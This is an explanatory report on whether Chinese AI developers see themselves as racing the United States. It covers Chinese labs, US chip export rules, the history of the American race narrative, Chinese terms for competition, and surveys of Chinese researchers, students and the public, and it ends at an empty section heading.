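# How Chinese AI researchers and companies see the US-China AI race

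## Background: the companies, the chip rules and the American story of a race

Americans often call the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence the "AI race". The term can mean China's effort to catch up with American models, a general rivalry between the two states, or a competition to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work. In most versions of the story, the people who build AI in China are the other competitor. Understanding whether they see themselves that way requires knowing who they are, which chips they can get, and where the American story came from.

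### The companies and the platforms

In the United States, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) build most of the frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. China has dozens of developers, as Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out, and they compete with one another as fiercely as with anyone abroad. Seven names come up most often:

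- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Its R1 model set off a fall of about $1 trillion in American technology stocks in early 2025.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, has a team that makes the Qwen models. Many of these are open-weight, which means that anyone may download and run the trained parameters.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seedance video generator.
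- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.
- Tencent, the games and messaging company, makes the Hunyuan models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes language and video models.

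Studies of Chinese opinion on AI draw mostly on a few platforms. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site. WeChat, which Tencent owns, is a messaging app where companies, journalists and hobbyists also publish articles. Weibo, like X, carries short public posts. Bilibili is a video site with a young audience, and Douyin is ByteDance's short-video app, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Government rules influence what circulates on these platforms, so it is not a free sample of what people think. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how, since March 2022, Chinese rules have required recommendation algorithms to favour "positive energy" and socialist values, although much of the wording is too vague for regulators to enforce.

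### Where Chinese models stand in late 2026

Chinese models trail American ones by some months, and the gap has varied widely. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four and a high of 14. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models. For most of 2025, its estimate had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A run of strong releases followed, and by August Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match Anthropic's flagship Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers*.

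That parity was short-lived. In late November the best Chinese model on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. The article also reports a measured gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It projects that the gap could reach nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

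The gap between Chinese and American models also varies widely by task, so whether a Chinese founder calls it small or large can depend on the task as well as the date. In *中美大模型2026年差距判断*, a June 2026 commentary published by Huxiu, Wang Lingyi judged that Chinese models had roughly caught up in everyday Chinese conversation, in small models that run on a home computer, and in short video. Wang expected them to need another one to two years to catch up in long programming jobs, where a model must work for hours without losing track.

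### What compute is for

Compute means the chips and machine time that a lab needs to train, test and run its models. The best-known use is training, in which a lab passes enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts billions of parameters. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Labs also use compute for experiments. Before committing to a large run, they try out ideas in smaller ones, such as a new mix of data or a change to the model's design, and many of those ideas fail. Serving users, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. Every answer uses some chip time, so the total grows with the number of users and the length of the model's reasoning.

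All three uses can draw on the same stock of chips. A company whose chatbot suddenly becomes popular may have to take machines away from its researchers, and a lab that has enough compute for one large training run may not have enough for the experiments needed to plan it. Some of the chips Nvidia designed for China are good at inference but poor at training, so Chinese labs can be short of chips even when China can buy them from Nvidia.

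### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The current US export controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The bureau tightened these rules a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and a companion rule on the chips.

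The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia adapted to each round of rules. The 2022 rules covered its A100 and H100 chips, so it made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek used the H800. In October 2023 the bureau restricted these chips too, by judging chips on their total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which has fewer processing cores but fast memory and suits inference.

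The Trump administration changed its policy on particular chips several times. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, then reversed itself that summer and in August approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia halted production late that month, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China*. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25%. Under a rule of 15 January 2026, the bureau began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

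Few of the chips got through quickly. Chinese officials told some companies in January that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. ByteDance and Tencent did not receive their first deliveries under Chinese import licences until August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained around 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia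 stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Both the US and Chinese governments have been holding these chips back, so a Chinese company that publicly complains about only one of them may be leaving something out.

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited this, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the old one and restricts the rentals directly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters in China more than a set amount of computing power. According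 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, the threshold equals roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab uses.

The bureau maintains that its 2023 rules already covered such rentals, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously told companies that providing computing power as a service fell outside the regulations. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, so in early December most claims about the rule's effect on Chinese labs are forecasts. Some restricted chips also reach China without a licence. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* counts at least 56 that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, though 56 chips would not be enough to equip a lab.

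### How the race story grew in the United States

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan read the plan as part of Beijing's economic strategy at the time. China's leaders wanted new sources of growth and thought of AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not yet see what generative AI could do.

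American technology and defence circles took the plan as a challenge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical piece from spring 2026, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the policy work the piece describes. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Also in 2017, according to *New Yorker* reporting that Transformer cites, Sam Altman argued to American intelligence officials that OpenAI should get billions in public money because China already had a "Manhattan Project" for AGI under way. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

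Others who warned about China had different things to gain. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018, after a privacy scandal, that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. The same year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

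Aschenbrenner's version of the story, a race to AGI, was fairly new in Washington. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people there had mostly talked about military and commercial rivalry. Afterwards, some senior Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that whichever country reached it first would hold a lasting advantage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument for tighter chip controls. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. They still speak of a "race" but define winning differently. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thinks the United States wins if the rest of the world runs on American technology.

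The fact that people profit from the story doesn't make it false, and Transformer allows that some of its promoters sincerely believe it. A stronger reason for caution is how easily the same premise supports opposite policies. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite competition with China, Anthropic to argue for withholding chips and Nvidia to argue for selling them. Cai Cuihong, who studies American policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that American companies' positions follow their business models, but that they share the belief that China is the main rival.

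Defenders of the race story have serious reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies its controls by citing the military value of advanced chips, and Beijing has an explicit policy of turning commercial technology to military use. China's leaders have also described AI as a historic opportunity to leapfrog the United States economically and militarily, according to MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. A government might also reasonably worry about losing a lead of only half a year.

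These reasons do not all depend on the same facts about China. The military case holds regardless of what engineers at DeepSeek think about AGI, because an army can use a chip or model built for something else. The claim that the two countries are racing to AGI is much easier to challenge, because it rests on what Chinese labs and officials are trying to do, and a number of China specialists think Washington has that wrong.

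### Why Chinese perceptions matter

American arguments about how fast to develop AI usually depend on an assumption about China. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks used it to argue that the United States could not risk slowing down through heavy regulation. His argument depends on Chinese developers continuing at speed and pulling ahead. People who want both countries to slow down, or to agree on limits, assume that someone in China would be willing to do the same. Slowing American development might also slow Chinese labs if they are mostly following American ones, but it would give them the lead if they are set on reaching AGI first.

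The beliefs of Chinese practitioners (the people who build models or run the companies that do) cannot settle this alone, because Beijing makes its own decisions about chips, money and regulation. But practitioners choose what the labs train, and they hear what Americans say about them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

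## What it can mean to say that one is in a race

A researcher at a Chinese lab who agrees that "we are in a race" might mean that the lab wants to match the best American models (catching up) or that China and the United States are rivals (national rivalry). The researcher might also mean that whoever builds AGI first will keep a lasting advantage (first to AGI), or just that the lab has to beat another Chinese company to the same customers (domestic competition). Any one of these can be true while the others are false, and they give people reasons to do different things.

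### Four beliefs

People who are trying to catch up believe that the best work is being done in America. They measure their models against American ones and try to close the gap, as a lab in Paris or Seoul might, without minding which country comes out ahead. They study each American release, try to reproduce it, and prefer methods already shown to work. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1 when the model came out in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own, R1. A lab that works this way would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did, because it would have less to follow.

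National rivalry is the belief that the two countries are competing for power, markets or influence, and that one's gain in AI is at least partly the other's loss. It requires no view about AGI. The innovation scholar Huang Ping (2025), in *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, calls the AI contest a trial of national strength. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, in *China’s AI Strategy*, wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Someone with this belief might choose a Chinese chip over a better American one for the country's sake, while an engineer who only wanted to catch up would choose the American one.

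First to AGI is the belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain a lasting advantage, so coming second is close to losing. The usual reason is that AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement, so a lead of a few months could grow instead of closing. Barath Harithas of the think tank CSIS, quoted in The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* (2025), says American planners expect the first country to reach AGI to "usher in the 100-year dynasty". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect such a race to bring secrecy, less safety research and less cooperation. A lab that thought it could win would also have reason to stop publishing its weights and to move chips from its products to its largest training runs. A lab far behind might hold the same belief and still publish its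 weights, since a free model takes customers away from the leader.

A founder can aim to build AGI, as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng does, without believing that the first company to build it would gain a lasting lead. The founder might instead expect competitors to match it within months. Arbel and Tokson think that is roughly what would happen, because knowledge about AI leaks quickly through papers, copied outputs and researchers who change jobs. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those depend on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. They also accept that self-improving AI is the best argument for a lasting lead, though they doubt the improvement would compound fast enough.

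Specialists disagree about how China's leaders see AI competition with the United States. After Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Stanford's DigiChina project collected reactions in *Forum: Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that Beijing sees a competition it can win through adoption rather than a race to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the leadership probably saw falling behind as an existential threat, and summed up its attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". One of his reasons was a growing sense in Beijing that the Americans intend to race to AGI and use the advantage against China.

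Loke and Triolo both describe national rivalry but differ over how much is at stake. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out that the official account of the session mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. This is only weak support for Loke's reading, because an official account contains what the leadership wants people to know. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) had also concluded that no such race was under way. The same caution applies here, because a secret programme, if there were one, would not show up in public behaviour.

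Domestic competition is the belief that a firm's most important rivals are other Chinese firms. It would remain true even if every American lab closed. A company that holds this belief watches its rivals' prices, hires away their researchers and tries to reach users first. Chinese firms competed heavily on price in the early summer of 2026. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI for less* that Xiaomi cut the price of one of its models by 99% in late May. In June, Tencent cut the price of a model by nearly 70%, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and Alibaba offered half off its newest Qwen model during a shopping festival.

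Provincial governments also compete. In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) counts more than 30 that back AI companies, often against one another, and notes that Anhui's plan justifies its investments by citing competition with other regions. Lin, a former CIA analyst, also argues that pressure at home explains much of what Chinese firms do abroad, including giving their models away and training on the outputs of American ones. If that is right, Americans who infer a national strategy from the spread of cheap Chinese models overseas may be seeing companies try to survive a price war at home.

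### The Chinese words

English uses "race" for all four beliefs. When Semafor's *China’s AI giants target enterprise profits* refers to "China's AI race", it means the struggle for market share among Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Chinese speakers more often use separate words:

- 竞赛 (*jingsai*) is a contest with a result, such as a mathematics competition or a race. "Arms race" is 军备竞赛.
- 竞争 (*jingzheng*) is competition in general, between firms, job applicants or states. It need not have an end or a single winner.
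- 追赶 (*zhuigan*) means to chase and catch up with someone ahead.
- 内卷 (*neijuan*), literally "curling inwards", is competition in which everyone works harder and nobody ends up better off. The usual English translation is "involution".

The difference between 竞赛 (race) and 竞争 (competition) matters most, because a Chinese speaker can deny the first and affirm the second without contradiction. Babic and Wong (2026), two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, do this in *各国须跳出将AI视为一场竞赛的思维* ("Countries must stop thinking of AI as a race"), an essay that Fortune China printed in Chinese and English. They write that global AI competition looks less like a race than like a stag hunt, a parable in which hunters can each catch a rabbit alone but can bring down a stag only together. The Chinese version uses 竞争 for the competition that exists and 竞赛 for the race that they reject, so translating both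 as "race" would make the sentence nonsensical.

Translation can also introduce the word "race" where the Chinese original does not use it. An interview with the Peking University computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu appeared in January 2025 under a headline that contains 竞争 (competition) and 争夺 (a struggle for control of something) but not 竞赛 (a race or contest). The English version, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, begins "The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and the translators chose the latter because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles a human mind. Since both "race" and "AGI" may be the translator's choices, an English quotation in which a Chinese speaker mentions a "race to AGI" is worth checking against the original.

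Chinese writers also use running metaphors. In a March 2026 Global Times roundtable (Li, Zhang and Wang, *环球圆桌对话*), Wang Yuanfeng describes Chinese science since 1949 as having started running, then caught up, and now running level with the world's best and leading in some fields. He compares it with "the world's leading level" and doesn't name the United States, so the passage is about catching up, though it could easily become a "race" in English. In the same roundtable, Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies accepts that Chinese and American companies will compete but objects to playing up even the milder word 竞争 ("competition").

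内卷 is the hardest of the four to translate. The English edition of the Zhu interview uses "dog-eat-dog", which conveys the ruthlessness but not the futility. Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) quotes an official who wants companies to stop "burning themselves out in a race to the bottom" on price. That is closer to the meaning, but it is another "race" that has nothing to do with the United States. Officials and founders complain that 内卷 is wasteful, whereas people usually speak proudly of catching up, so a study that labelled both "race" would mix complaints with ambitions.

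### Three hard cases

Zhu gave the speech behind that interview on 11 January 2025, days before DeepSeek released R1. Yuan (2025) reports in *Song-Chun Zhu* that he argued general AI is a technological competition but even more a struggle to control the narrative. In Zhu's view, Americans have convinced the world that the need for huge amounts of data, computing power and chips is a barrier other countries cannot overcome. Investors elsewhere then lose confidence, he argued, and their capital flows to the United States, where it pays for more research and widens the real gap.

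This is a strong form of national rivalry, since Zhu wants China to seize the initiative and gain influence over how the world talks about technology. But Zhu rejects catching up as a strategy, saying that China cannot simply imitate the West, and quotes the slogan 你打你的、我打我的. This is a saying of Mao's about war, and more literally means "you fight your way, I'll fight mine". The published translation, "you do you, and I'll do me", loses the sense of fighting on one's own terms and sounds like advice to mind one's own business. Zhu is also scathing about domestic competition, and calls the 2023 "Battle of the Hundred Models", when Chinese companies rushed out similar chatbots, a waste of society's resources. Zhu does not suggest in the article that the first country to build general AI would stay ahead for good.

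Zhu had a professional stake in the argument, because Zhu's own research programme relies on small amounts of data and has its own test for general AI. That work would matter less if computing power decided everything. Zhu also sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body, and used official phrases such as "self-reliance" in the speech. The speech is good evidence that a Chinese scientist can be intensely competitive towards the United States while refusing to follow the American approach to AI, but it is poor evidence of what engineers at the commercial labs think.

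Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, objects to the race narrative but writes that giving it up "does not require abandoning competition". Xiao's May 2026 essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, argues that the narrative leaves out how much the two countries' research and supply chains depend on each other, rewards speed over safety, and leads each side to see the other's precautions as threats. Xiao wants the two governments to manage shared dangers separately from their competition, starting with small steps such as technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about AI accidents.

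Xiao published a separate article with a similar title, *Beyond the AI race*, in China Daily in August 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. It reports a growing perception that China is "no longer merely catching up" and contrasts two "competing visions" for the future of AI. In one, AI is a strategic asset to guard with export controls and alliances, and in the other it is a public good to share with poorer countries. Xiao credits China with the second vision and cites its pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries.

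That is still a competition for the approval and business of the rest of the world. Di Dongsheng recommends winning over the same countries as a matter of national strategy. Xiao may well sincerely want cooperation, and the safety proposals are specific enough to take seriously. But the August article was written in English by a governance scholar for a state newspaper that foreigners read, and criticising the American race story there can itself serve China in its rivalry with the United States. The article rejects a race to be first to AGI but not national rivalry, so counting it as "Chinese experts reject the AI race" would be only partly right.

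The third case comes from an American observer, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington. In *China is running multiple AI races*, published in March 2026, he argued that China is racing in efficiency, adoption and physical machines. His example of efficiency is quantization, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Alibaba's version can halve the memory a model needs. For adoption, Chan points to free Chinese models, which have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The physical machines include robotaxis, AI smartphones and humanoid robots. Chan thinks Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones do, with exceptions such as Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu.

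Chan's account describes three fields of work but leaves open whom the companies think they are competing with in each. A lab that makes its models more efficient may be trying to catch up with American labs despite having fewer chips, or to undercut a Chinese competitor on price. A ministry may promote Chinese models abroad out of national rivalry, while the company that built them only wants customers. Makers of cars and robots compete mostly with other Chinese makers. The phrase "several races" usefully corrects the idea that everyone is heading for AGI, but it describes what companies do, which is only indirect evidence of what they believe.

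In a Brookings podcast that June, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously without making AGI the overriding goal. The other guest, R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, agreed that "race" oversimplifies, but he thought the idea was "more baked into the dynamic in China", while Americans use it more to justify policies. The two remarks are compatible if Edelman was talking about national rivalry and Chan about a race to reach AGI first.

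### What would count as evidence

The same action can have several motives, so the most useful evidence comes from situations where the four beliefs would lead people to make different choices.

| Belief | Evidence that would show it | What people can mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | Research plans that take American models as the target, and change when those models change | A benchmark chart at a product launch, which may only be advertising |
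| National rivalry | Choices that cost a company money or quality but help China against the United States, without an order from Beijing | Patriotic phrases at official events; Chinese chips bought because nothing else was on sale |
| First to AGI | A stated view that the winner's lead would last, along with growing secrecy and chips moved from products to the largest training runs | An ambition to build AGI |
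| Domestic competition | Prices, hiring and release dates that follow those of other Chinese firms; founders who name those firms as their main rivals | Price cuts that only reflect lower running costs |

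## What surveys have asked, and whom

A search, mostly in English, found no survey that asked at least a few hundred Chinese AI practitioners whether they think they are racing the United States. One may exist in Chinese, or inside a company or ministry. For now, any percentage presented as the view of Chinese lab researchers on the rivalry probably comes from another group, such as students, the general public or researchers who left China years ago.

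### Chinese researchers in international surveys

The closest thing to a direct question comes from a survey conducted in autumn 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) describes the survey and its results. The team emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. Respondents rated how important it was for tech companies and governments to manage particular issues over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Each respondent saw five issues drawn at random from a list of 13, which included "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI".

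Respondents overall gave this issue 1.77, easily the lowest score on the list, compared with 2.52 from the American public in an earlier poll. Researchers with a first degree from China rated it higher (2.26) than those with first degrees from the US (1.90) or Europe (1.59), though it still came tenth out of 13 issues among the Chinese-educated. Only 17 people in that group answered the question, so their true average could plausibly be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.6, and the difference from the American-educated group is not statistically significant.

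High and low scores are also hard to interpret, and they don't show whether respondents feel part of a race. Someone might rate the issue as important because they fear an arms race or because they think American restrictions are unfair. Zhang and colleagues point out that a low score could come from someone who thinks the risks are real but that companies and governments can't do much about them.

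Most of the 17 probably didn't work in China either. The survey asked only respondents working in the US or China about trust in the two countries' militaries, and just ten of the 126 answers came from people in China. Researchers who had studied in China trusted both Chinese and Western tech companies more than American-educated researchers did. That doesn't look like simple national loyalty, although trusting a company is different from wanting it to win the AI race.

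Figures for Asia are a poor substitute for figures on China. In the same survey, researchers with first degrees from anywhere in Asia gave US-China competition an average of 1.84, so those from the rest of Asia must have averaged about 1.6, close to the Europeans. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but that gap may not hold for Chinese researchers. In an earlier survey in that series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent with a Chinese first degree expected human-level AI in 28 years, against 76 for the median respondent with an American one. Expecting AGI fairly soon makes it easier to believe in a race to build it first, but researchers can expect it soon without believing there is a race.

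A survey in June and July 2024 included a much larger group of people working in China. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written recent AI papers. Of those who named the country they worked in, 8%, or about 300 people, named China. The questionnaire was only in English, and the paper does not report the answers from China separately.

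O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 0.2% of the answers, or about seven, concerned geopolitics. This is limited evidence against a sense of rivalry, because respondents could name only one worry, and a person who thinks their own country is doing well in a competition may not be worried about it. The survey also asked whether AGI is inevitable and whether AI should advance as quickly as possible. Across all countries, people who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI to advance as quickly as possible. The answers to these two questions would be more helpful if the researchers broke them down by country.

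In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one participant said Chinese companies are "very application oriented" and mainly want to make money. That would fit domestic competition better than a race to AGI. But this is one person's description of other people, and the study presents its comparisons between countries as speculative.

### Chinese scholars on strong AI, 2021

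Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, led a survey that reached far more people in the field in China. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) uses "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence. Between May and July 2021, the team collected 1,032 valid responses through an open link, which they also shared on WeChat. About 300 respondents (29%) were AI scholars or worked in AI development. The rest came from other sciences, the humanities and unrelated jobs. The total includes 63 people with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies. People who follow an AI ethicist's WeChat posts may think about these questions more than their colleagues.

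About 77% of all respondents thought that people should develop strong AI, and 68% thought it would pose an existential risk to humanity. Among the honoured experts, the figures were 79% and 72%. Many respondents must therefore have held both views. People in the United States often explain that combination by citing a race, arguing that the technology is dangerous but a rival will build it anyway. The respondents gave other reasons for developing it, such as higher productivity, freedom from dull or dangerous work, and space exploration. However, Zeng and Sun report no question about the United States, so the respondents had little prompting to mention a rival.

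Zeng and Sun found that 89% of respondents gave some date for strong AI, including those who chose "after 2120". The most popular choice was 2050. A later article misreported the 89% as around 90% of respondents expecting strong AI only after 2120. Zeng and Sun did conclude that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than experts abroad, but the 89% can't support that, because it includes early dates as well as late ones.

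The survey closed 16 months before the release of ChatGPT and 15 months before the first American chip controls. Only about 5% of the honoured experts thought an autonomous AI could match a human by 2030. Among the animals listed, the most common answer was the fruit fly, at 21%. Few of these experts would probably give that answer now.

### The student survey of April 2024

In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), Nick Corvino and Boshen Li asked younger people a wider set of questions. They surveyed 1,028 students, 518 at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited the students in April 2024 through Treehole (树洞), a pair of online forums, each open only to one university's current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan. The respondents were volunteers and could be studying any subject,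 so they were not a random sample of students or a sample of future AI engineers.

| Statement or question, shortened | Agree (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80 | 12 | 7 |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35 | 21 | 43 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26 | 14 | 61 |
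| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 18 | 33 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 | 19 | 64 |

(The summary at the top of the article has lost some digits and gives 31% for support for regulation and 7% for the cooperation result. The figures in the table come from the body.)

Only the statement about cooperation mentions the United States, and it concerns safety. Most of these students (61%) saw a need for the two countries to work together, but their answers don't show whether they saw the countries as rivals. A student could think AI unsafe without cooperation while believing either that the two countries were racing to AGI or that the race was an American invention.

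It is also easy to read too much into the answers on a pause. Corvino and Li asked about a worldwide pause, which would not have made China fall behind, so students who opposed it may simply have liked AI. American adults were more supportive, with 58–61% in favour in a YouGov poll the year before, but that poll covered the whole country, while the students came from two elite universities. Zeng's group had also surveyed a Chinese sample, in which about 27% supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and 6% supported a pause on all research on large models.

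Corvino and Li did not ask students whether China and the United States were in a race, which country was ahead, whether it mattered who built AGI first, or what they thought of the chip controls. The students replied nine months before DeepSeek released R1, when far fewer people abroad took Chinese models seriously. Some of them may now work at Chinese labs, and their jobs, stock options or a shortage of chips may have changed their opinions.

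### What the Chinese public thinks of the United States

Pollsters have asked the general public much more directly about rivalry, though not about AI. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, two American non-profit organisations, commissioned a telephone poll of 1,002 adults in mainland China, conducted between 25 April and 16 June 2025. Interviewers called randomly chosen mobile numbers, and the margin of error was about four percentage points.

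The results show that the Chinese public sees the United States as a rival but does not want all-out confrontation. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report that 83% did not consider the United States a friend of China and 55% called economic competition with it a major threat. But 61% wanted Beijing to combine friendly cooperation with efforts to limit American power, depending on the situation. Another 23% wanted mainly cooperation, and 15% wanted mainly to limit American power.

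A second report on the same poll, *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, found that about 48% of respondents preferred a shared leadership role for China in the world and 41% a dominant one. Three quarters thought technology and innovation were very important to China's influence. Graduates favoured shared leadership by a wider margin, 57% to 35%. This is a weak hint about the views of AI researchers and engineers, many of whom are graduates, but an engineer who has spent three years working around American chip rules may not think like the average graduate.

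These opinions also changed quickly. The US and China announced a trade truce on 12 May, while interviewers were still making calls. The share of the public who favoured a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% before the announcement to 28% after it. A survey of AI researchers in the week after a new chip rule might likewise get quite different answers from one a month earlier.

A newer poll finds that many Chinese people see the United States as both a danger and a potential partner. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* covers 2,506 adults, whom a Chinese survey company drew from its panel to match the population on age, sex and region. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 73% called the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller pilot in summer 2025. But 68% thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation. Respondents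 to the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, a poll by CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University, similarly supported trade with the United States even though they believed it was trying to contain China.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military uses of AI, included Chinese respondents. On scales from 1 to 7, they scored 5.24 for belief in AI's benefits and 4.56 for belief in its risks. They thought it fairly appropriate for AI to identify targets for future air strikes (5.41) and agreed that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control (5.49). Several questions refer to an unnamed "enemy", so the answers do not show whether respondents had the United States in mind.

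### Polls that asked other people

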